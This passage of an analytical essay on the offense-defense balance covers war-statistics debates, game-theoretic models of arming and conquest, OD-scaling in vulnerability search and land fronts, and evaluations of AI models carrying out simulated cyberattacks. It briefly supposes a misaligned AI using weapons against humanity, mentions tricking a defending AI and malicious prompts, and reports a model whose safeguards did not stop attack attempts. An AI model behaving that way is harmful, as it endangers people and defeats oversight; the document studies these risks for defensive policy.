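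Averaging the ratios does not solve the problem, because there is no agreed rule for doing so. Suppose that the compound ratio between Countryland and Nationplace is now 3:1, and that the ratio between Countryland and Stateground, the neighbor with a secret stock of germs, is 1:50. The essay suggests using the geometric mean, which is the square root of 3 × 1/50, or about 1/4, so the system as a whole favors offense. But the ordinary average of 3 and 1/50 is about 1.5, which favors defense. If both ratios are written the other way up, as many scholars do, the ordinary average is about 25 in favor of offense.

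The geometric mean at least gives the same answer whether the ratios are written as defense to offense or offense to defense. But many safe pairs can hide a dangerous one. If nine pairs have a ratio of 3:1 and a tenth has 1:50, the geometric mean is about 1.8, which favors defense even though Stateground's germs are as deadly as before. The essay mentions two alternatives. One gives more weight to conflicts that would do more harm. The other checks whether any pair falls below some threshold, because a rogue AI might exploit the weakest pair.

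The choice of rule also affects how dangerous political fragmentation looks. Ten states form 45 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. Adding states need not make the world more dangerous if the average matters, but it probably will if the worst pair matters, since each new state adds pairs that might be very dangerous. Most of these pairs have no quarrel or are too far apart to fight, so the number of pairs overstates the danger.

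The essay concludes that people who worry about catastrophes put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions that maintain alliances and deal with threats. Countryland, for example, might have done better to ally with Stateground than to build walls. This is a reasonable conclusion about priorities, but cost ratios are still useful, because Countryland would need to know which attacks are cheap to know which alliances it needs most.

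### Six centuries of adaptation

Even if it makes sense to speak of a typical balance, technology may not change it much. Maxwell Tabarrok argued this in an essay, and Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of the world's per-capita death rate from war from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a great deal from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes.

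Tabarrok suggested that the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend. Invaders have to hold what they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers. Inventors of a new weapon can expect rivals to copy it, so they have a strong reason to look for a defense. Potential victims also adapt, and they will spend more on protection when they have more to lose. When accurate rifles made it possible to shoot a president from half a kilometer away, bodyguards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

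Military history has many cases of such adaptation. In the early fifteenth century, new siege cannons could break down medieval walls. Italian architects then designed fortresses that offset much of the cannons' advantage. On the Western Front in 1915, Allied offensives gained almost no ground. By 1918, both sides had learned to combine infantry and artillery better, and the Allies were also using tanks, so attacks gained much more ground.

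O'Keefe objected that deaths in war do not measure the balance. The theory predicts more wars when offense has the advantage, but it also predicts longer wars when defense does, as in 1914–18. Suppose attack becomes easier, so wars become twice as frequent but half as deadly. The death rate would stay the same even though the balance had changed. A flat line on Tabarrok's graph is therefore consistent with either a stable balance or large changes whose effects cancel out.

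O'Keefe thought changes in territory might be a better measure, much as Van Evera used the falling number of states in ancient China. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. This suggests a large long-run change, but not necessarily in the ease of attack. States also grew because they learned to tax and govern people over long distances, and some of their land was nearly empty or purchased.

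O'Keefe also noticed that, according to the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, while several in each century since then did. He took this as a sign that military technology has become more destructive, which is different from favoring the attacker. One reader suggested that wars may instead have come to involve more of the world. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed 4.5 percent of the local population, but it hardly affected the global rate because it was confined to a small area. The world wars killed people on several continents at the same time. O'Keefe agreed this was a good point. If the reader is right, the danger to humanity as a whole may have grown because independent states now fight in the same wars, even if those wars are no worse for the countries involved.

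O'Keefe's most important reply is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many conquered peoples never regained their independence, even though their conquerors later had to defend themselves against someone else.

Victims can adapt only if they survive the first attack. In the second half of 1941, the Soviet army suffered about four million casualties, including three million prisoners. But it had hundreds of miles in which to retreat, and by 1943 it had learned to stop German tanks. France fell in six weeks in 1940, before it could adapt. Trager and his coauthors suggest that the French might have adapted if their capital had been in Bordeaux instead of the northeast. A graph covering six centuries cannot show how long a particular country has to adapt.

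O'Keefe was mainly concerned with a conflict between humanity and a misaligned AI, where Tabarrok's reasons for stability might not apply. A human army that poisons the air needs a defense against the poison because its own soldiers have to breathe. An AI that no longer needed human labor could use such a weapon without first finding a defense. The need to defend oneself therefore restrains only attackers who share their victims' weaknesses. This argument leaves open whether an AI could build the weapon or would want to use it.

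### When easier attack leaves states better off

Most scholars assume that states become worse off as attack becomes easier. Trager, Bressler and Dafoe built a mathematical model in which this is true only up to a point.

The model has two identical states. In each period, both decide how much of their income to spend on arms, see what the other has bought, and then choose whether to attack. Arms are useful only in war, so buying them leaves less to spend on everything else. If neither state attacks, they share whatever is in dispute and face the same choices in the next period. If there is a war, the winner takes the other's territory and everything in dispute and never has to arm again, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

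The chance of winning comes from a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's investment into its expected success. If the attacker has forces *A*, the defender has forces *D*, and the cost ratio is *r*, the attacker's chance of victory is

*A* / (*A* + *rD*)

When the ratio is three, an attacker with the same forces as the defender wins one time in four, and needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance. (The paper writes the balance the other way up, so that a higher number favors attack.)

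When the ratio is very high, each state can deter the other cheaply with a small army. As the ratio falls, both have to arm more heavily to deter an attack, so they remain at peace but have less to spend on everything else. Eventually they cannot afford enough arms to deter each other, and they go to war.

Once attack has the advantage, making attack even easier helps states in two ways. First, they spend less on arms, because who attacks begins to matter more than who has the larger army. If two armies are equal, an attacker that adds a tenth to its forces raises its chance of victory from 50 to about 52.4 percent when the ratio is one, but only from 90 to about 90.8 percent when the ratio is one ninth.

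Wars also become shorter as the ratio, *r*, falls. In the fullest version of the model, a war is a series of operations, and each ends in victory for one side or in a stalemate that leads to another operation. Trager and his coauthors assume that the chance of a stalemate is *r*/(1 + *r*), so a war takes 1 + *r* operations on average. That is eleven operations when the ratio is ten, two when it is one, and 1.1 when it is one tenth.

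Welfare, measured as the value of both states' present and future payoffs, therefore follows a U shape as attack gets easier. It is highest when defense has a large advantage, lowest when offense has an intermediate advantage, and in between when attack is very easy. Fearon had suggested that easy conquest might make war rarer because leaders fear losing everything. In this model, easy conquest makes war more likely but less destructive, and the war ends the rivalry.

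A war can raise total welfare. Suppose, using invented figures, that two states each have a yearly income of 100 and spend 40 on arms, which leaves 120 between them. After a quick war, the winner keeps its own 100, gets 50 a year from the loser's territory and pays 10 a year for the war, for a total of 140. The loser has nothing, but each state had an even chance of winning before the war, so each could expect an average of 70, compared with 60 in peace.

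Japan is one of the paper's historical examples. From about 1467, hundreds of warlords fought each other, and castles made it hard for any of them to conquer the rest. Toyotomi Hideyoshi's siege cannons helped overcome the castles in the late sixteenth century, and after 1600 a unified Japan had more than two and a half centuries of peace and greater prosperity. But unification also left Hideyoshi with a huge, idle army, which he sent to invade Korea in 1592, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Whether easier conquest improved welfare depends partly on whether the harm to Koreans is included.

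The model also has an exception in which neither state will attack, however easy attack is, because each would lose more from war than it would gain from even certain victory. The paper calls this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggests that it may hold today for many countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally that would use them on their behalf.

Conversely, defense can have the advantage without bringing peace. In the simplest version of the model, a state may attack despite poor odds if the prize is large enough, though it would rather have its rival attack first. The paper compares this to German thinking at Verdun in 1916. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, hoped to provoke the French into attacking his guns and expected five French casualties for every two German ones. The battle lasted almost a year and caused more than 700,000 casualties, split about equally between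 the two sides.

The U-shaped result may fail if a single successful attack can do irreversible damage. In the model, easy attack raises welfare because the winner can enjoy the peace that follows and spend less on arms. The loser's destruction counts only as lost income, which the winner's gains can outweigh. If a weapon devastates civilization, nobody is left to enjoy those gains. Even if the winner survives, the total in the invented example falls from 120 to 50 or less when the war kills the losing population, ruins its land and halves the winner's income.

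A well-informed government would not start such a war, because the Pyrrhic victory condition would hold. But governments often misjudge. The paper lists six invasions that the attackers expected to be swift but that became long wars of attrition, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. Small groups that want destruction for its own sake would not care about the losses. Even a war that leaves most people alive could put a bad regime in power with no rival left to remove it. Trager and his coauthors mention this danger and say their results do not support conquering the whole world.

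### Specifying the conflict

The results about the cost of war and the size of the prize refute the strong claim that the balance alone decides whether political fragmentation is dangerous. Two pairs of states can have the same cost ratio, yet one pair may stay at peace because victory would be ruinous while the other fights because victory would be very profitable. This is true even if the U-shaped result is wrong. By Biddle's argument, states with the same weapons may also face different dangers because one uses them better.

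People can resolve the problems of definition and of multiple balances by saying which conflict they mean. "Attack has the advantage" is too vague to test, but researchers could investigate whether a small group could infect an unvaccinated city for less than the city spends on protection. Tabarrok's argument would be more damaging if he were right, because a balance that hardly changes could not explain why some periods are more dangerous than others. But deaths in war cannot establish that the balance hardly changes.

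The weak form of this view, that the balance matters more than the number of powers, may still be true for some kinds of attack but not others. A pathogen that is cheap to produce and that anyone can release could be dangerous however few states there are, while the danger of a conventional invasion may depend more on how many allies the victim has.

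## How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Even for a given attack, attacker and defender, the cost ratio can change with how much the two sides spend. A country that can afford only half of a border wall gets very little safety for its money, because attackers will go around the end. If it doubles its budget and finishes the wall, it gets far more than twice the protection. A ratio that is accurate at one level of spending may therefore be badly wrong at another.

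Garfinkel and Dafoe compare their half-built wall to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend them along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, Germany would have had a stronger army, but France might have had no gap. They think the war would plausibly have gone notably better for the defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance scales, meaning how it changes as both sides invest more, whereas most earlier scholars had treated it as a fixed property of an era's technology.

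### Two ways to measure an attack

They start from a contest success function in its most general form:

expected success = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's. Success can be a quantity, such as the area of land an army captures. Investment can be money, military capability or the welfare each side gives up. Money is the easiest to measure, but lost welfare often matters more to a government's decisions.

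With the function that Trager and his coauthors used, *A* / (*A* + *rD*), doubling both armies doesn't change the attacker's chance of victory, so the cost ratio is the same at every level of spending. Other functions don't have this property, and Garfinkel and Dafoe use two measures to track how the balance changes under them as both sides invest more.

The first measure, ratio-for-success, compares the defender's investment with the least the attacker could spend to reach a fixed level of success. Their ratio is the inverse of the cost ratio, so a cost ratio of three is one third in their paper.

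The second measure, success-from-a-ratio, is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two sides' spending. For example, it could show how much land an attacker would take from a defender with an equal budget. The two measures usually move together. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, for cases where both measures favor the attacker at first and the defender later as both sides invest more.

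### Searching for the same flaws

Their clearest example is the search for software vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone break into a computer. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. Attackers and defenders both search for vulnerabilities, but a defender who finds one can fix it.

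The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from searching for flaws, because the flaws they find are unlikely to be the ones that attackers find. If he was right, more searching by both sides strongly favors the attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his argument holds when both sides search a little, but not when they search a lot.

Suppose the defender's software has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

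min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker finds one flaw, and there is a 90 percent chance the defender has missed it, so the attacker gets 0.9 zero-days on average. With five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of them on average, which leaves 2.5 zero-days. With ten units each, both sides find all ten flaws, so the attacker gets no zero-days.

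The table also shows what an attacker needs to spend to expect one zero-day, which gives the cost ratio at each level.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker with equal effort | Effort needed for one zero-day | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | Unlimited |

The same conflict is slightly defense-dominant at the top of the table, clearly offense-dominant in the middle, and impossible for the attacker to win at the bottom, even though neither side's technique changes. Someone who measured the ratio at five units might conclude that software favors the attacker, which is true at that level of effort but not at ten units.

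The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because a flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day. If both search in the same order at the same speed, the attacker never gets a zero-day. The short-run effect of automated searching is therefore hard to predict, because better tools work like extra effort for both sides, which at first helps the attacker, but may also lead both sides to the same flaws.

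### Breaking through a defended line

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike anywhere along the front, and the defender cannot tell where, so the defender spreads its forces evenly while the attacker concentrates on a few points. The attacker can concentrate its forces only so much, because soldiers and vehicles packed too closely get in each other's way and make a good target for artillery.

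In the main example, the front has ten points, the maximum density at any point is one unit of force, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. (A common military rule of thumb is three to one.) The attacker's success is measured by the size of the force that gets past the line.

If each side has one unit, the attacker puts all of it at one point, where the defender has only a tenth of a unit. The attacker loses 0.2 units in the fight and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker breaks through at two points and gets 1.2 through. The attacker also gets 1.2 through with three units each, but only 0.8 with four and none with five. At five, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the densest attack possible, so in this model even an attacker with fifty units would fail.

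The idea goes back at least to 1960, when the military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front, and that an attacker can exploit the gaps if there are fewer. John Mearsheimer and others later used this reasoning to estimate how large an army NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion. In 1991 Biddle and his colleagues built a model with several dozen parameters, and it also favored the attacker at first and the defender later as both armies grew. This suggests that the result does not depend on the simplicity of the ten-point example, though agreement between models is weaker evidence than a comparison of real battles would be.

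Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, so German commanders had to spread their troops among several plausible sites. The Allies were already concentrating nearly as many troops as they could usefully land, and Sword Beach was congested. If both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans might have been able to defend every site comfortably, while with much smaller forces the Allies might have had too few men to achieve their objectives on the mainland.

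In the model, equal arms cuts can also make both countries easier to invade. If two neighbors each have five units, neither can invade the other, but if both cut their armies to three, an attacker can get 1.2 units through. They would have to disarm much further before the danger fell again.

### Missiles and drone swarms

Garfinkel and Dafoe then looked for what the two examples have in common. They describe an attack surface as a set of separate routes an attacker might use, such as points on a border or flaws in a program. Four conditions together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

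- Local defense superiority: if the defender covers a route as fully as possible, almost nothing gets through there.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every route this fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender on at least one route, and to succeed there.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails on every route, but achieves something if it succeeds on one.

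An attacker cannot succeed without investing. As both sides begin to invest, the attacker finds gaps in the defense and succeeds more often. Once the defender has covered every route, the attacker's success falls back to about zero. These conditions are sufficient to produce this pattern, called offensive-then-defensive scaling (OD-scaling), but it can also arise in other ways.

Missile defense meets three of the conditions but probably not defensive saturation. Consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If it divides its interceptors evenly among the missiles, the expected number of hits is

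*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* is the number of interceptors, *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. For example, let *P* be one half and *Q* be 0.8. If ten missiles face twenty interceptors, two missiles hit the ship on average. If a hundred missiles face two hundred interceptors, twenty hit it. To keep the average at or below two hits, the ship would need six interceptors for each of the hundred missiles, or six hundred. It would have to multiply its interceptors by thirty to offset a tenfold increase in missiles.

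The formula would stop applying if the ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because so many interceptors would interfere with each other and endanger friendly forces. A ship also has limited room to store them. So they expect growth in the number of missiles to favor the attacker at every level. Attack still isn't always cheaper than defense. A ship with excellent interceptors may be quite safe from a small attack, but it becomes less safe if both sides' arsenals grow in proportion.

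They were less sure about drone swarms, which were still speculative when they wrote in 2019. Defensive drones could coordinate their movements, hover in one place and destroy several attackers in turn, so they might fill the air around a target in a way that interceptors can't. If so, growth in both sides' swarms would help attackers at first and defenders later. But guns or other weapons that make an area impassable might defend better than drones, in which case the number of defensive drones would matter less.

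### When defenders cannot fix everything

Finding a flaw removes it only if somebody then fixes it. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and its defender fixes 90 percent of the flaws it finds before an attacker can use them. If both sides search equally hard, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises to about 28 as they search more, then falls to ten once both have found everything. Having only ten flaws left is a large improvement if each one allows separate damage, but hardly any if the attacker needs only one way in.

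Some flaws are much harder to fix than others. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on AI that can hack on its own, contrasts standard cloud software, which owners can update quickly, with household appliances and industrial equipment, which owners rarely update and sometimes can't. It concludes that such AI will not give attackers or defenders a permanent advantage, and that the outcome will depend on the system under attack.

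Even when a fix exists, people have to install it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that releasing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then attack everyone who has not installed it yet. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender's discovery always hurts the attacker, but a discovery revealed this way can temporarily help an attacker who would never have found the flaw alone.

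This delay could cancel much of the benefit of faster tools. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* summarizes modeling by Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson at Georgetown University in which attackers can write exploits instantly and defenders can write fixes instantly. After a hundred days, 30 percent more systems are exposed than without the new tools. Installing fixes five times faster, however, cuts the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25 percent. Writing fixes faster has a limited benefit in the model because organizations still take time to install them.

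Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that the scaling argument assumes defenders will invest as attackers do, when many organizations put little effort into security. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Such firms may have been making a reasonable bet, since there were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them, but Murphy and Stone expect the bet to fail as AI makes each attack cheaper. The model also predicts that defenders do badly if only attackers invest more, so this objection doesn't refute it. But the shift toward defense depends on defenders investing more too, which many may not do.

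### When new flaws keep appearing

The search model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws while the two sides are looking. But companies constantly change their software, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this, saying that the defender has the long-run advantage if it can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) worked out what a defender needs against attacks that are inputs to an AI system, such as malicious prompts. The defender eventually blocks every attack, with probability one, if three conditions hold. The number of possible attacks must be finite, each attack that still works must have at least some fixed chance of being discovered in each round of testing, and every repair must work and last.

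The defender may be able to block every possible attack fairly quickly. If there are *N* possible attacks and each has at least a chance *ε* of discovery in every round, the defender can be 99 percent sure of having blocked them all after ln(100*N*)/*ε* rounds. With a thousand attacks and a 5 percent chance of discovery, that is 231 rounds. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about fourteen more. So as long as the number of attacks is finite, it matters much less than whether testing can reach all of them.

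This guarantee weakens if the attack surface keeps growing, for example because the AI system accepts longer and longer conversations. The defender can still block each attack eventually, but at every moment some attack may still work. If one new flaw appears each week and the defender takes three weeks to find and fix each one, about three flaws will be open at any time, however long the defender keeps working. An attacker who keeps searching may find one of them.

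But the defender may not have to close every flaw to be safe. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and repairing damage, and an attacker who then decides how hard to search. If the defender spends enough, searching is no longer worthwhile for the attacker, even though some attacks would still work. Like the attacker's dilemma, this stops only an attacker who weighs costs against gains.

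*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic result. In its model, new flaws arrive continually, and once the defender finds them, they wait in a queue for repair. Each flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers. The average number of times attackers exploit a flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than the defender finds flaws and more slowly than the defender clears the queue.

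In the paper's example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while the defender finds flaws at a rate of 0.25 and clears the queue at a rate of 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. If AI then doubles the abilities of both sides, the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, but the defender's rate of discovery rises to only 0.50. The average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite because a few flaws stay hidden for so long and attract so many attackers, even though attackers don't exploit every flaw forever.

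The example shows that equal improvements don't always keep a defender equally safe, but the result depends on what doubles. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, which is why their growth rate nearly quadrupled. If attackers also left twice as fast, the same formula would give an average of about seven exploits, down from the original 34. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite. So the model doesn't give a general reason to expect that faster tools on both sides will help attackers.

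### Several rounds and several attackers

In both main models, each side uses all its forces at once. This matters most for the claim that even a huge army cannot break a fully defended line. When one unit attacks a point held by half a unit, the two forces destroy each other, so a second wave would find the point undefended unless the defender had moved reserves there. A larger attacker could therefore eventually win. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for reinforcements does not change the basic pattern. They expect the same of models with several rounds, but had not explored those in depth.

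The models also have only one attacker and one defender, while a country in a multipolar world may have several enemies. With ten flaws and five units of effort on each side, one attacker gets an average of 2.5 zero-days. Three attackers who search independently, with five units each, together find on average about 4.4 of the five flaws the defender missed. But if the defender has found all ten flaws, there are no zero-days left to find, however many attackers search.

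On land, extra enemies can also raise the investment needed to saturate the defense, besides adding potential attackers. A country that fears a second neighbor has a second border to guard. If its front grows from ten points to twenty, the five units that once stopped any attack leave only a quarter of a unit at each point. A single neighbor with five units can now get 2.5 through, and the country needs ten units to be safe.

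This would get worse if attackers cooperated and better if defenders did. In the search model, Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender. That is optimistic for a fragmented world, because many governments probably keep some of the flaws they find for their own attacks. Some of the searching counted as defense may therefore be supplying the attackers.

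### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can also decide how much to spend after looking at the defense. Ebel and Mitra examine this choice in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Extra effort gains the attacker little when a system is either very easy to break into or very secure, so a system between these extremes can attract the most investment. A modest improvement in defense may therefore provoke a larger attack, unless the defender can afford to improve it much more.

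*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers an attacker who uses AI to study the defenses it faces. The attacker works on evasion if the defender is good at detecting intruders, or sets off as many alarms as possible if the defender is good at sorting them. The more defenses there are, the more an attacker gains from learning to undermine them, so up to a point, defensive spending encourages more spending on attack.

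In this model, further defensive spending achieves less and less compared with further spending on attack. In the second half of OD-scaling, by contrast, defense becomes more effective as it fills the remaining gaps. The results differ because Bono's defender always leaves some chance of a breach on every route, so it never gets the nearly perfect local coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe require. Which model fits better depends on the type of defense. An attacker can respond to the repair of a particular flaw only by looking for another, but it can learn to fool a program that looks for suspicious behavior.

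Bono also studies defenders who have many systems to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, but limited attention for signs of an attack. Suppose a defender divides its attention equally among 100 systems. If a warning on one system is useless for protecting the others, the attacker's relative advantage at the start is 100 times what it would be with one system. That multiple drops to about nine if a warning is even a tenth as useful on the other systems, and the number of systems has no effect if every warning is fully useful on all of them.

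Organizations could get more of this benefit by sharing warnings. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, defensive AI systems are likely to become more powerful if they share what they find, because one discovery can protect everyone who uses the same program. But Bono argues, without a formal proof, that organizations will share too little, since each pays for its own contribution while others get most of the benefit. They may also spend too much on private defenses that only push attackers toward someone else. Rival states will probably share even less, because they also have capabilities to hide from each other.

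### Three ways technology shifts a balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways a new technology can affect the offense-defense balance. It can create a new kind of conflict, as computers made cyberattacks possible. It can change the results of an existing kind of conflict while investment stays the same, as the machine gun did for invasions before the First World War. Or it can change how much both sides invest without changing the contest success function.

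Scholars have paid less attention to the third possibility, perhaps because they mostly studied wars between human armies. New technology rarely multiplies the number of soldiers a country can send to the front, but it can multiply software much more easily, since running another copy costs little and computing power keeps getting cheaper. The military analyst Paul Scharre has suggested that swarms might someday include billions of drones. As conflicts become more automated, their scale could therefore change much faster than it used to.

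One technology can work in more than one of these ways. A better program for finding flaws increases the effective effort of both sides, but it can also change the contest success function by making both sides find more of the same flaws. So people who disagree about whether AI favors attack may each be right about the effect they have in mind. To predict the overall result, they would need to know how strong each effect is and how many flaws there are to find, which nobody knows for most software.

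### A dangerous transition

If a conflict follows OD-scaling, the worst period may come while both sides are becoming more capable, after the early stage when attacks achieve little and before defenders have covered every route. The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* applies this idea to software today. It expects AI to search programs so thoroughly that defenders gain in the long run, but predicts a "bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027" because organizations are slow to install fixes. This forecast depends on defenders reaching the stage where they have covered every route.

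If investment by both sides eventually favors defenders, slowing both sides down equally could be a mistake, because it would prolong the dangerous period before that point. Speeding up both sides would shorten that period, though speeding up only the defenders, as Buterin proposes, would be better still. With missiles, however, growth may help the attacker at every level. If so, speeding up would only increase the danger, and an agreement to limit numbers makes more sense.

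A transition can also give attackers a reason to hurry. A government that has collected zero-days may expect most of them to become useless once its rival has better tools. Van Evera thought this kind of closing window leads declining states to start preventive wars. The prospect of better defenses can therefore make an attack more likely now, at least if the potential gain is worth the risk of retaliation.

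Countries will also come out of the transition at different times. Suppose two states each have ten flaws in their own software and at first put two units of effort into finding them. An attacker who also has two units gets 1.6 zero-days from either state. Later the attacker and the richer state can each afford ten units, while the poorer state still has two. The attacker now gets nothing from the richer state but eight zero-days from the poorer one, five times as many as before.

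On land the result is similar. In the ten-point example, a country with two units of force lets 1.2 units through when its neighbor has two, and six when its neighbor has ten. Being poor doesn't shorten the border it has to defend. A rich country that needs five units to be safe may easily afford them and have little reason to notice that its neighbors can't.

Richer states can help poorer ones defend software more easily than borders. If everyone uses the same program, a fix that a large company pays for also protects a poor country, provided someone there installs it. Installation is often the difficult part. IAPS identifies hospitals and public utilities as defenders that lack the resources to update their systems quickly, and whose essential work an update can disrupt. Software that only the poor country's government uses gets no such help unless somebody chooses to examine it.

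A lead in technology may not protect the richer states forever either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers what happens when an AI capability approaches a ceiling, so that those who develop it later can do nearly as well as the leaders. Until then, a leader may be able to protect itself with a better version of what attackers have. Near the ceiling it loses that advantage, and its safety depends on whether the capability favors attack or defense. The number of states and groups that catch up matters little if defenders can block every route of attack by then, but otherwise each one is another potential attacker with tools nearly as good as the leader's.

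## Software attacks and AI that finds vulnerabilities

Software is the best place to check whether heavy investment eventually favors the defender, because attackers and defenders already use AI to search for flaws. Policymakers have usually assumed that attackers have the advantage in computer networks. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argued that they had neither clearly defined the offense-defense balance nor measured it.

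Slayton compares what each side gains from an operation, minus what it costs them. Complicated software helps the attacker because the defender is unlikely to find all the flaws first. But the defender has complete access to its own machines, while the attacker can reach only parts of them. A well-run organization can also check software for common errors before using it and keep scanning and updating it afterwards, so the same program may be easy to attack at one company and hard at another. Slayton therefore attributes most successful break-ins to poor management and the attackers' simpler goals.

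Slayton's main case is Stuxnet. Breaking into a network is fairly cheap, but to sabotage Iran's centrifuges the attackers also had to know how Iranian engineers ran them, down to the pressure settings. Engineers share much of this knowledge without writing it down, so collecting it takes spies on the ground. Slayton judged that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Judged by cost alone, defense did well, but the attack happened anyway because both sides cared far more about the fate of the nuclear program than about what they spent on Stuxnet.

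By her account, skilled labor made up most of the cost for both sides. AI could change the balance because it can replace some of that labor for both attackers and defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He asked how better AI would affect each one and identified 44 possible effects, but did not find that they favored either side overall.

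Some of the effects help defenders. A company can run the largest AI model it can afford on its own network, while an intruder's AI is limited to the computing power it can use there without setting off an alarm. Defenders can also test a product by having an AI attack it before they sell it, and decide not to release it if the result is bad. Other effects help attackers. Companies will have more code to protect because AI writes it quickly, and many will add AI components that an outsider can manipulate. An intruder might trick a defending AI into shutting down the systems it protects.

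These effects are hard to add up, partly because there is no agreed starting point. Lohn mentions that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

### Tests of AI attackers

Researchers have measured attack more often than defense. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, summarizes the main British results. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on how well publicly available AI models could carry out a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. Eighteen months earlier, the best model had made almost no progress. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of the attack and nearly six times as many steps as the earlier model, equivalent to doubling about every seven months. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack,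 and the models' activity was fairly easy to detect.

By July, several models could finish a test of this kind. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to make it open-weight, which would let anyone with enough computing power download and run it. One test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, would take a human expert about twenty hours. In another, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers.

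| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Flaws exploited with the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 for the strongest |

The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have received less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

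An attacker can afford to repeat an attack that succeeds only one time in ten, because each attempt costs about £65. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 88 percent. Lohn thinks this could make cyberattacks more attractive to governments, which have been reluctant to rely on them for important operations because any single attack is uncertain. But the calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because repeated attempts on one network will often fail for the same reason, and each failure may warn the defender.

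These results don't show whether AI favors attack overall. Because the simulated network was weakly defended, the tests measure the effect of improving only the attackers and don't cover the case where defenders approach saturation.

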